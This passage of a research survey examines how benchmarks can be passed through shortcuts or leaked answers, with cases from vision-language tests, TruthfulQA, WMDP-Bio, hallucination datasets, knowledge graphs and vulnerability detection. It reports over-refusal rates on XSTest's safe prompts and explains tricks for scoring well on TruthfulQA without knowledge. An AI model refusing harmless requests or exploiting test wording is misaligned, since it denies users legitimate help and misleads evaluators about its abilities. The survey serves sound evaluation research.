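The gap hardly moved for four of the seven models: both versions of InternVL2.5, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the ordinary LLaVA-Video-7B. Their changes, from −0.5 to +0.9 points, are about as large as random deletion can produce. Brown and colleagues note that the gap widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores, which had the most room to fall. High blind scores can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3-9B and InternVL2.5-26B had the same blind score on the original benchmark (32.5), yet the gap grew by 2.2 points for InternVL3-9B and only 0.5 for InternVL2.5-26B. InternVL3-9B also rose from fifth to third place.

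The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, which is why Brown and colleagues describe the result as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement.

Later papers have used the debiased version to argue that their models don't rely on shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points less on the debiased version, and takes the small drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. But the seven models in the table dropped by between 2.1 and 8.4 points, and Cambrian-S dropped by only 7.8 despite having the highest blind score. A drop of 6.3 points is therefore typical of these models, and without blind scores it is weak evidence of what they relied on to answer.

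Newer general-purpose models have no such before-and-after comparison. *ReTAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 61.0 for GPT-5.5, 48.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B on the debiased version. These scores are averages over eight question types instead of over all questions, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The original version is still in use. In November 2026, *SpatialMind* reported a score of 72.3 on it, which it described as the best result for a model of its size.

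### MMStar and MMMU-Pro

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark drawn from six older ones. Eight language models tried to answer 22,401 questions without the images, and no more than two models got 11,607 of them right. From those 11,607, three experts chose 1,500 that needed the image and covered a range of skills and difficulty. The best of 22 text-only models scored 26.4% on the finished set, compared with 24.6% for random guessing.

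Some models scored well below chance without the images because they often declined to answer, and this distorts the paper's measures. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with the images, and the paper reports a gain of 43.6 points from seeing them, which implies a blind score of 13.5%. Compared with guessing, which would score about 25%, the gain is about 32 points. To detect contamination during visual training, the paper also subtracts the score of the underlying language model from the blind score of the vision model built on it. The highest value on MMStar is 17.6 points, for Monkey-Chat, which scored 24.8% blind while its language model scored 7.2%. Since 24.8% is about what guessing gives, the difference could come entirely from Monkey-Chat declining fewer questions.

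Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) revised MMMU in three steps to make *MMMU-Pro*. They first had four text-only models attempt each question ten times, and excluded questions that at least three of the four got right more than half the time. From the rest they drew 1,800 questions, spread evenly over 30 subjects. Human experts, with help from language models, then raised the number of options from four to ten and dropped 70 questions with a weak connection to their image. The third step put each question inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model has to read it from the picture. The official score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions.

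| Model | MMMU (validation set) | Filtered, four options | Filtered, ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 65.8 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 58.3 | 55.0 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

Removing the questions that can be answered without the image accounts for 4.4 points of GPT-4o's fall, the extra options for 10.7 and the screenshots for 4.3. The 4.4 is approximate because the questions left after filtering are a new sample from MMMU, not a subset of the validation set.

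Much of GPT-4o's 10.7-point fall is due to fewer lucky guesses. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, then to score 64.7% with four options it must have been able to answer about 53% of the questions without guessing. With ten options, it would then score about 58%, which explains about 7 of the 10.7 points. The new wrong options may account for the rest by being more plausible.

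The screenshots test a different ability. They keep all the textual cues, since a model that can read the question in the picture can still answer it from knowledge. They also changed the ranking most. LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell from eighth of 22 models on MMMU to thirteenth on the screenshots.

Newer models score nearly as well on MMMU-Pro as on MMMU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8 on MMMU and, with tools, 84.6 on MMMU-Pro. That gap is 4.2 points, compared with 17 between GPT-4o's MMMU score and its official MMMU-Pro score. Newer models can still answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the image, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the benchmark is free of shortcuts.

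### Medical images

The medical questions that GPT-5 answered well without images came from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, which describes a patient and shows one or more images. GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without. On similar questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removing the images lowered its score more, from 80.9% to 67.6%. Some of its correct answers without images come from legitimate medical reasoning, because a good doctor can also diagnose some conditions from a description.

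Gu and colleagues picked 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed couldn't be answered without the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of them correctly without the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When they replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20.0%. So GPT-5 must have used the original options, either because they contained a clue to the right answer or because they matched a question it had memorized.

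Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested such signs directly on six medical benchmarks. Thirteen open-model configurations averaged 62.6% with everything shown, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they used GPT-5.4 to make the options in these questions more alike in length and detail, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Models chose the edited wrong options more often and the unedited ones less often, which is good evidence that length mattered, though the edits may also have made those options more plausible.

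Training a model on the text of a benchmark can raise its score without images much further. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision models they compared it with, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not had the training questions to learn patterns from.

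Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six general and medical benchmarks, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with the images would keep two thirds of that by guessing at random. However, GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess, so blind tests that use such a prompt may miss some shortcuts.

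To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, and 77% of MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images.

| Model | MedXpertQA-MM, full | MedXpertQA-MM, cleaned | MicroVQA, full | MicroVQA, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
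| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 39.1 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 41.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM after the deletions, but a two-point lead on the 514 remaining questions could easily be chance. The rule also deletes many sound questions, because models can guess the right answer without the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the rule would delete about half of a benchmark that had no shortcuts.

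Repeated attempts can separate questions a model can reliably answer without the image from those it guesses correctly by luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 522 visual tasks and tests GPT-6 Astra without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four of them all three times.

Strict filtering can also leave a benchmark with too many bad questions. Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired three of their medical benchmarks to make a 1,000-question set. Models scored only 5.2% on it without the image, far below chance, so the selection seems to have favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. They scored 26.6% with the image, and slightly higher, 28.5%, with the image and options but not the question. A fault in the item or its data was the most common cause of error, accounting for 29 of 70 sampled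 wrong answers.

Balancing the answers when building a benchmark avoids some of these problems. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and spreads the correct options evenly across the answer positions. Text-only accuracy was 44.6%, about five points above chance. The same paper reports that text-only accuracy on MedBookVQA, which comes from medical textbooks, is 24 points above chance.

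*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), shows how unbalanced answers can inflate scores. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On a group of questions where the answer was always "yes", a text-only medical model scored 91.8%, more than any of the vision models that used the X-rays. On a group with a more even mix of answers, the text-only model scored 46.4%.

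Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for which the correct answer was the opposite. Three of the five vision models changed about half of the answers they had originally got right. A fourth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the X-ray. The fifth changed its answers about as often when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the same as when it was the opposite.

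## Can truthfulness and hazardous-knowledge tests be passed on wording alone?

Some widely used tests can, to a considerable extent, be passed on wording alone. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. A classifier given only six features of an answer's wording, such as how often it contains words like "no" and "not", tells TruthfulQA's right answers from its wrong ones 69% of the time. WMDP-Bio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and always choosing the longest of its four options is right 46% of the time. Shortcuts like these raise a model's score on both tests, which makes it look more truthful on TruthfulQA, and more dangerous on WMDP-Bio, than it is.

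### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA dates from 2021 and has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a false belief, which a model can pick up by imitating human writing. The best model in the original tests was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. In the original format, models write their own answers, and a person or another model compares these with lists of right and wrong answers. The lists include many paraphrases because models may word the same answer differently.

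The multiple-choice format MC1 reuses those lists. It usually sets one right answer among four or five wrong ones, some of which mean the same thing. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that two simple rules could exploit this with the question hidden.

The first rule is to choose the odd one out. One item asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Two of the six options are that you will fall in. The other four are that you will drown, that you will die, that you will fall in love with yourself, and that nothing will happen. Only the last option doesn't describe an event, so it is the odd one out, and it is the correct answer. The second rule is to drop any option that implies another, because only one option can be right. If "you will drown" were right, "you will die" would be right too, so you can eliminate "you will drown".

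Turner and Kurzeja applied the rules to 256 items. Random guessing would score 22.4%, and always choosing the odd one out would score 73%. A decision tree that applied both rules, then guessed among the options remaining under whichever rule eliminated more, would score 79.6%, compared with 80.8% for the best published result they knew of. The 79.6% is theoretical because it relies on labelling the items by hand, and Turner later added that a logical error in the labelling might make it slightly too high. The decision tree scored 66.6% when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules. Even that score may depend partly on knowledge of the world, since the information that lakes are harmless may help a model single out "nothing".

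### The two-option version

TruthfulQA's creators responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs one right answer with one wrong one, so neither can be the odd one out. They explained that the original MC1 code scored each answer separately, by the probability the model assigned to it. Showing a model all the options at once became common later, and this makes the odd-one-out rule possible. For the new version, they hand-picked wrong answers that state the misconception and, where possible, resemble the right answer in format and length.

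They also compared models on both versions. The scores were highly correlated, and nearly every model did better with two options. They reasoned that capable models would have done better on the old version if its extra options had helped them eliminate answers, and concluded that past results were probably valid.

That argument is incomplete because it is much easier to guess correctly between two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% on the new version and about 61% on MC1. Tricks would have to add about 14 points to its MC1 score before MC1 looked easier. The comparison is therefore evidence against heavy use of the tricks, but not against moderate use. TruthfulQA's makers recommended the new version anyway, in case future models exploit the old one. EvalScope's *TruthfulQA* page, part of the documentation for a model-testing tool, still lists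 MC1 and its variant MC2.

### Six features of the wording

The two-option version has a different shortcut. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, computed six features for each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
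- the share of words that are different from one another

They did this for the 790 questions that have a suitable wrong answer, which gave 1,580 answers. They then trained and tested a logistic regression on the answers alone, using five-fold cross-validation and keeping both answers to a question in the same fold. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

Negation is the main cue. "No" occurs in 195 right answers and 49 wrong ones, "not" in 96 right and 38 wrong, and "nothing" in 61 right and 0 wrong. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. The effort to match answer lengths seems to have worked fairly well, since right answers average 9.4 words and wrong ones 8.6.

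Namjoo and colleagues point out that 68.9% was higher than the best TruthfulQA score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, but they add that the two figures measure different things. The top model on that leaderboard, Granite 3.3 8B, was also small, so the comparison doesn't show that six features beat the strongest models.

A more basic objection is that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a truthful answer will probably contain a negation. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't make the answers so easy to guess from wording. Their argument seems right for a test used to compare models. A model that denied every surprising claim would do well on TruthfulQA without knowing which claims are false, and would fail on surprising claims that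 are true. But the objection does mean that some of the pairs carrying the cue are good questions.

### Removing and restoring pairs

Namjoo and colleagues' cleaning method, Audit-Prune, scores each pair by how strongly it reinforces the pattern that the classifier uses:

b = Σ |β| × |Δz|, summed over the features on which the pair leans the same way as the whole dataset

Δz is a feature's value in the right answer minus its value in the wrong answer, all divided by the feature's standard deviation, and β is the classifier's weight for that feature. Suppose a question asks whether goats eat tin cans. The right answer is "No, they do not" and the wrong one is "Goats eat tin cans and other rubbish". The calculation below uses invented weights and standard deviations and leaves out three of the features.

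| Feature | Right answer | Wrong answer | Δz | Leans the same way as the dataset? | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 2 | 0 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 | Yes | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Opens with a negation | 1 | 0 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Number of words | 4 | 7 | −3 / 4 = −0.75 | No | 0.2 | 0 |

The score is 3.45, and nearly all of it comes from negation. Length contributes nothing, because right answers are usually longer and this one is shorter. If the wrong answer had contained the negations instead, the two negation features would also have contributed nothing. Pairs like that tend to stay in the dataset, where they make negation a less reliable cue.

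Audit-Prune then works in a loop.

1. Fit the classifier to the pairs that are left, and measure its AUC on held-out pairs.
2. If the AUC is above a chosen limit (0.53 for the released version), compute every pair's score, delete the pair with the highest one and go back to step 1.
3. Once the AUC is at or below the limit, go through the deleted pairs and restore any whose return keeps it there. Repeat until no more can go back.

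The last step restored 89 pairs, leaving 476 of the 790. On these, the classifier had an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. Recomputing the scores after each deletion matters, because a simpler variant that ranked the pairs once and deleted them in that order never brought the AUC below 0.583.

An AUC this low was guaranteed because the procedure continued until the AUC fell to that level. It shows that this type of classifier can no longer predict much from these six features, but the wording may still contain other cues. A language model fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 83% on the full two-option version, so the six features captured only some of the cues in the answers.

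The deletions also changed the mix of topics. Only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions were kept, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics, compared with 14 of 16 about misquotations. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, and every category did keep at least one pair. Superstitions are a natural subject for a test of false beliefs, and the true answer to a question about them is often "nothing happens". Models rank in much the same order on the remaining 476 pairs as on the full set, but those pairs include few questions on some of its central topics.

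### Comparison with AFLite

AFLite deletes items that simple classifiers can predict from embeddings. Namjoo and colleagues adapted it to delete whole pairs, then measured how well the six features still separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Pairs kept | AUC after Audit-Prune | AUC after AFLite | AUC after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.519 | 0.586 | 0.710 |
| 476 | 0.528 | 0.603 | 0.715 |
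| 536 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.716 |
| 588 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.713 |

AFLite removed about half of the leakage at 476 pairs without using predefined cues. Audit-Prune removed more, but the comparison uses the measure Audit-Prune was designed to lower. AFLite may also have removed cues that the six features don't capture, along with some questions that were merely easy.

### Two new test sets

A better test of the cleaning is whether classifiers trained on the cleaned pairs rely less on wording when they judge new answers. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write two sets of 131 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and personally checked the answers.

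In the "adversarial" set, the cues point to the false answers, which open with a negation, contain a hedge and are longer than the true ones. The true answers are short, plain assertions. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is that healthy organs eliminate toxins without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The "natural" set consists of ordinary factual questions, and the model that wrote the answers was told to ignore style.

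They used nine language models to turn answers into embeddings, and trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings to pick the true answer. They trained each classifier separately on all of TruthfulQA, on 476 random pairs, and on the 476 cleaned pairs. The first two columns below give averages over the nine models. The last two give results for the classifier that uses only the six features.

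| Training pairs | Nine models, adversarial | Nine models, natural | Six features, adversarial | Six features, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 790 | 48.6% | 62.9% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Random 476 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 0% | 58.9% |
| Cleaned 476 | 58.5% | 60.6% | 0% | 67.9% |

On the adversarial set, the cleaned pairs gave better results than the full set despite being fewer. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models. With embeddings from Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so this classifier still chose the false answer more often than the true one, and the cleaning can't have removed every misleading cue. On the natural set, the cleaned pairs did about as well as a random selection of the same size.

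The adversarial set is a severe test, though some of its sentences are awkward. The language model that screened it flagged 40 of the 111 pairs written with the final instructions because restyling had slightly changed the meaning of the false answer. Namjoo and colleagues kept those pairs after checking the truth of the answers against sources. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA learn to use wording as a cue, but much weaker evidence about chatbots that answer the questions without such training.

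### The same audit on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to 13 other datasets. These are some of the results.

| Dataset | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Language inference | 0.591 |
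| FEVER | Fact-checking | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

A low AUC doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. SNLI's AUC is only 0.591, yet fastText labelled 67% of its hypotheses correctly without the premises. The six features were designed for TruthfulQA and don't capture cues such as the word "sleeping" in SNLI.

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated samples, and a filtering step selected difficult ones (*HaluEval*, 2023). The filter evidently didn't control for length, because hallucinated answers in the question-answering part average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Without the features for length and word variety, the classifier's AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544. Turner and Kurzeja had already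 found that calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

Length might be a fair clue to hallucination in real use. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that language models' hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. But in HaluEval the correct answer is a short phrase and the hallucinated one a full sentence, and a chatbot is unlikely to answer that briefly whenever it is right.

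HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, inherited the problem by copying 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA. The six features have an AUC of 0.971 on those items. *Token-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way for models to hallucinate less as they write, uses the HaluEval part of HaluBench as one of its six tests. The length of the benchmark's stored answers matters less if the models in that test write their own.

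The length cue can also make an experiment misleading. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector on HaluEval, then hid the source text from it. Its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. They took the overall drop as confirmation that the detector reasons about the source, and suggested that made-up answers to questions are often implausible enough to spot without it. Length is a simpler explanation for the question-answering result, since a length rule alone does so well.

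Chundru and Biswas then trained a small language model to prefer HaluEval's correct answers to its hallucinated ones. Its hallucination rate, as measured by their detector, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. They caution that the training and the detector both rely on HaluEval. The model may have learned partly to give shorter answers. Comparing answer lengths before and after training would help to check this.

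*MedHallu* (2025) has a less obvious cue. It contains 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a hallucinated one written by a model. Word count alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features, so balancing the lengths would probably not be enough to remove the cue.

### Hazardous knowledge, where a low score is the goal

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues designed the questions to cover topics related to dangerous knowledge while leaving out the most sensitive information (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The current version has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026). Researchers use it to check whether unlearning, the process of removing knowledge from a model, has removed hazardous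 knowledge.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) similarly treats lower WMDP accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning. Such conclusions depend on what a model with no relevant knowledge would score, which may be well above the 25% expected from random guessing if the model can exploit the wording.

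In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can be kept from learning hazardous biology by leaving it out of their training data. To check whether WMDP-Bio could be answered from wording alone, they gave three language models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

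All three models picked the right answer from the answer choices alone on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, that number would have been about 180, so something about those questions made them easier to guess. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. The published percentages imply that the three models' choices-only accuracy on the remaining questions is about 34%, 29% and 27%. Accuracy had to fall, because every question removed was one that all three models had answered correctly.

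They then compared three 6.9-billion-parameter models that they had trained from scratch. One was trained on unfiltered data. The second was trained with a "strong" filter, which removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms. The third was trained with a "weak" filter, which used a classifier to keep some of those documents in the last stage of training.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
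|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, not 39.9%, so one of its figures must be slightly off.)

Filtering lowered scores on both subsets, so the evidence that it works doesn't depend on the shortcut questions. On the 868 questions that were kept, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above, so filtering removed about half of the advantage over guessing.

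The 405 removed questions can't all have been solvable by test-taking tricks alone. Filtering biology texts out of the training data lowered scores on them by 24 and 17 points, more than on the other questions. If a model could just pick the longest option, for example, ignorance of biology would hardly matter. A model that knows some biology may recognise the only true statement among four, or work out what the question must have been. Balepur and colleagues also found that it matters how a model succeeds without the question. Across the benchmarks they examined, models did much better on items that could be answered from the options alone, but slightly worse on the ones their method classed as having a shortcut.

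In the table, the unfiltered model scores 52.8% on the full test but 43.2% on WMDP-Bio Robust, although its knowledge is the same. This 9.6-point drop is about three quarters of the drop that the strong filter produced on the full test. A developer who compared a new model's Robust score with an old model's full-test score could mistake the change of questions for a gain in safety.

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test, more than either filtered model, so a model could score 40% while knowing very little. To further reduce the effect of guessing, O'Brien and colleagues removed the list of options and measured the probability a model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length. On the 1,076 questions for which this worked, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The 9 or 10 points they kept on WMDP-Bio Robust may therefore come largely from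 comparing options, although a model may also have knowledge that this harder format doesn't reveal.

A low score could also mean that a model is bad at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio Robust, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference between their scores.

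In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents that a separate model had rewritten to be false. They expected scores to fall, but on several measures scores rose. False documents shouldn't teach right answers, so the wording of the test might explain the rise. They suggest that familiarity with biological language helped the models exploit cues in the test.

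Wording can also distort tests of whether unlearning lasts. Researchers often try to undo unlearning by training the model further, and treat a rise in score as recovered knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP after such training. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but some of the apparent recovery may have been better guessing.

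Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests have a related weakness. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used test sets rely heavily on words with overtly negative associations. Alarming words can also make a model refuse a harmless request. The XSTest benchmark pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones, and in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of the safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%.

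## How far do scores fall when the answer itself had leaked into the data?

In the best-documented cases, the fall ranges from less than a point to nearly all of the model's lead over chance. The model in these cases had access to the answer or a near copy of it, not just a hint such as laughter after a line. One classifier appeared to identify from brain signals which of 40 kinds of picture a person was looking at. It was right 83% of the time, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the pictures were shown in random order. Two recent coding agents lost 14 and 21 points when they could no longer look up existing fixes, while an older one lost almost nothing. Most of the repairs also changed something else, such as the labels or the amount of training data, so the fall rarely measures the effect of the leak alone.

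### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. In link prediction, a model receives a triple with its subject or object missing and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate. Suppose the training set contains the invented fact (*The Glass Harbour*, directed by, Mara Lind) and the test set contains (Mara Lind, director of, *The Glass Harbour*). A program that has detected that one relation is the reverse of the other can answer the test question by looking up the training fact.

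Two standard benchmarks, FB15k (part of the Freebase database) and WN18 (part of the WordNet dictionary), were full of such pairs. Toutanova and Chen reported the problem in 2015 and released FB15k-237, which leaves out the reversed relations. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues credit Toutanova and Chen with finding that the leak affected 94% of WN18 and 81% of FB15k. They then measured how much the leak raised scores, and made WN18RR to replace WN18.

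To do this, they wrote a rule that searches the training set for pairs of relations in which a triple nearly always comes with its reverse. The threshold for "nearly always" allows for reverses that ended up in the held-out data, so for FB15k it is about 82%. Given a test question, the rule looks for the reversed triple and puts any matches at the top of its ranking. If it finds none, it ranks the right answer at random. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position. A model gets 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.25 if it always ranks it fourth.

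| Method | WN18 | WN18RR | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | 0.963 | 0.35 | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| DistMult | 0.822 | 0.43 | 0.654 | 0.241 |
| ComplEx | 0.941 | 0.44 | 0.692 | 0.247 |
| R-GCN | 0.814 | not tested | 0.696 | 0.248 |
| ConvE | 0.943 | 0.43 | 0.657 | 0.325 |

The rule had the best score of any method on WN18. Dettmers and colleagues write that it also matched the state of the art on FB15k, but after they corrected an error in its code, three models beat it there.

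On FB15k-237 the rule is useless, and the trained models lost between a half and two thirds of their scores. Not all of that drop is due to the leak, because FB15k-237 is also smaller, with 237 relations instead of 1,345 and 272,115 training triples instead of 483,142. ConvE, which Dettmers and colleagues designed, went from behind ComplEx and R-GCN to well ahead of them. But they report that they couldn't reproduce some better published scores for older models on FB15k-237, so ConvE's lead may be partly due to tuning.

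WN18RR, the repaired version of WN18, still contains symmetric relations such as "similar to", where one triple gives away its mirror image. The rule puts the right answer first for 35% of WN18RR's test questions, and the trained models do so for only 39% to 41%. WN18RR also has a new fault. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), 212 entities in its test set never occur in training, so about 6.7% of the test facts are impossible to predict sensibly.

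Researchers were slow to adopt the cleaned versions. Dettmers and colleagues list several papers from 2016 that still used the originals, and suggest this was because nobody had shown how serious the leak was. *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) describes FB15k-237 and WN18RR as commonly used, but *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* (2022) still uses the originals alongside their replacements.

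### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability detector predicts whether a function in a program contains a security flaw. BigVul, a popular dataset for this task, comes from commits (recorded code changes) that fixed known flaws. It labels the old version of every function changed in these commits as vulnerable.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe three problems with the BigVul dataset. Programmers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same commit as a security fix, so harmless functions get labelled as vulnerable. In a manual check, only 25% of the functions labelled as vulnerable really were. About 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had an exact copy in the training set. The split was also random, so a model could train on later code and be tested on earlier code, or train on one function from a commit and be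 tested on another with the same flaw.

Their replacement, PrimeVul, addresses all three problems. They merged four datasets and removed duplicate functions that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed in the commit, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. In manual checks, 86% to 92% of these labels were right. They put the oldest 80% of the data in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set, and kept all functions from the same commit in the same set.

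| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |

These are F1 scores. The abstract highlights StarCoder2's fall from 68% to 3%, but the 3% is for a model trained on BigVul, where most of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong. Such a model would do badly on correct labels even without a leak. StarCoder2 scored 18% when trained on PrimeVul, so a fall of 50 points is a fairer estimate. StarCoder2 also went from first to last, though only three points separate the five models in the last column.

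The leak probably accounts for only part of those 50 points. Exact copies can explain at most 12.7 points of lost recall, although functions from the same commit may have leaked more. Relabelling also shifted the task from finding functions that a security fix had changed to finding the ones with the flaw.

F1 also falls as vulnerable functions get rarer. Suppose a detector catches 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its F1 is 67% if one function in 20 is vulnerable, but 61% at PrimeVul's rate of 2.7%. Accuracy hides all of this because always answering "not vulnerable" would score 97.3% on PrimeVul's test set, slightly more than StarCoder2 scored.

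Ding and colleagues also paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and labeled both safe in 88%, so it had evidently learned very little about what makes code unsafe.

PrimeVul quickly became popular. *VulInstruct* (2025) calls it widely adopted, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares detection systems on its pairs after reproducing each system's results on that system's original dataset.

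### Interviews about depression

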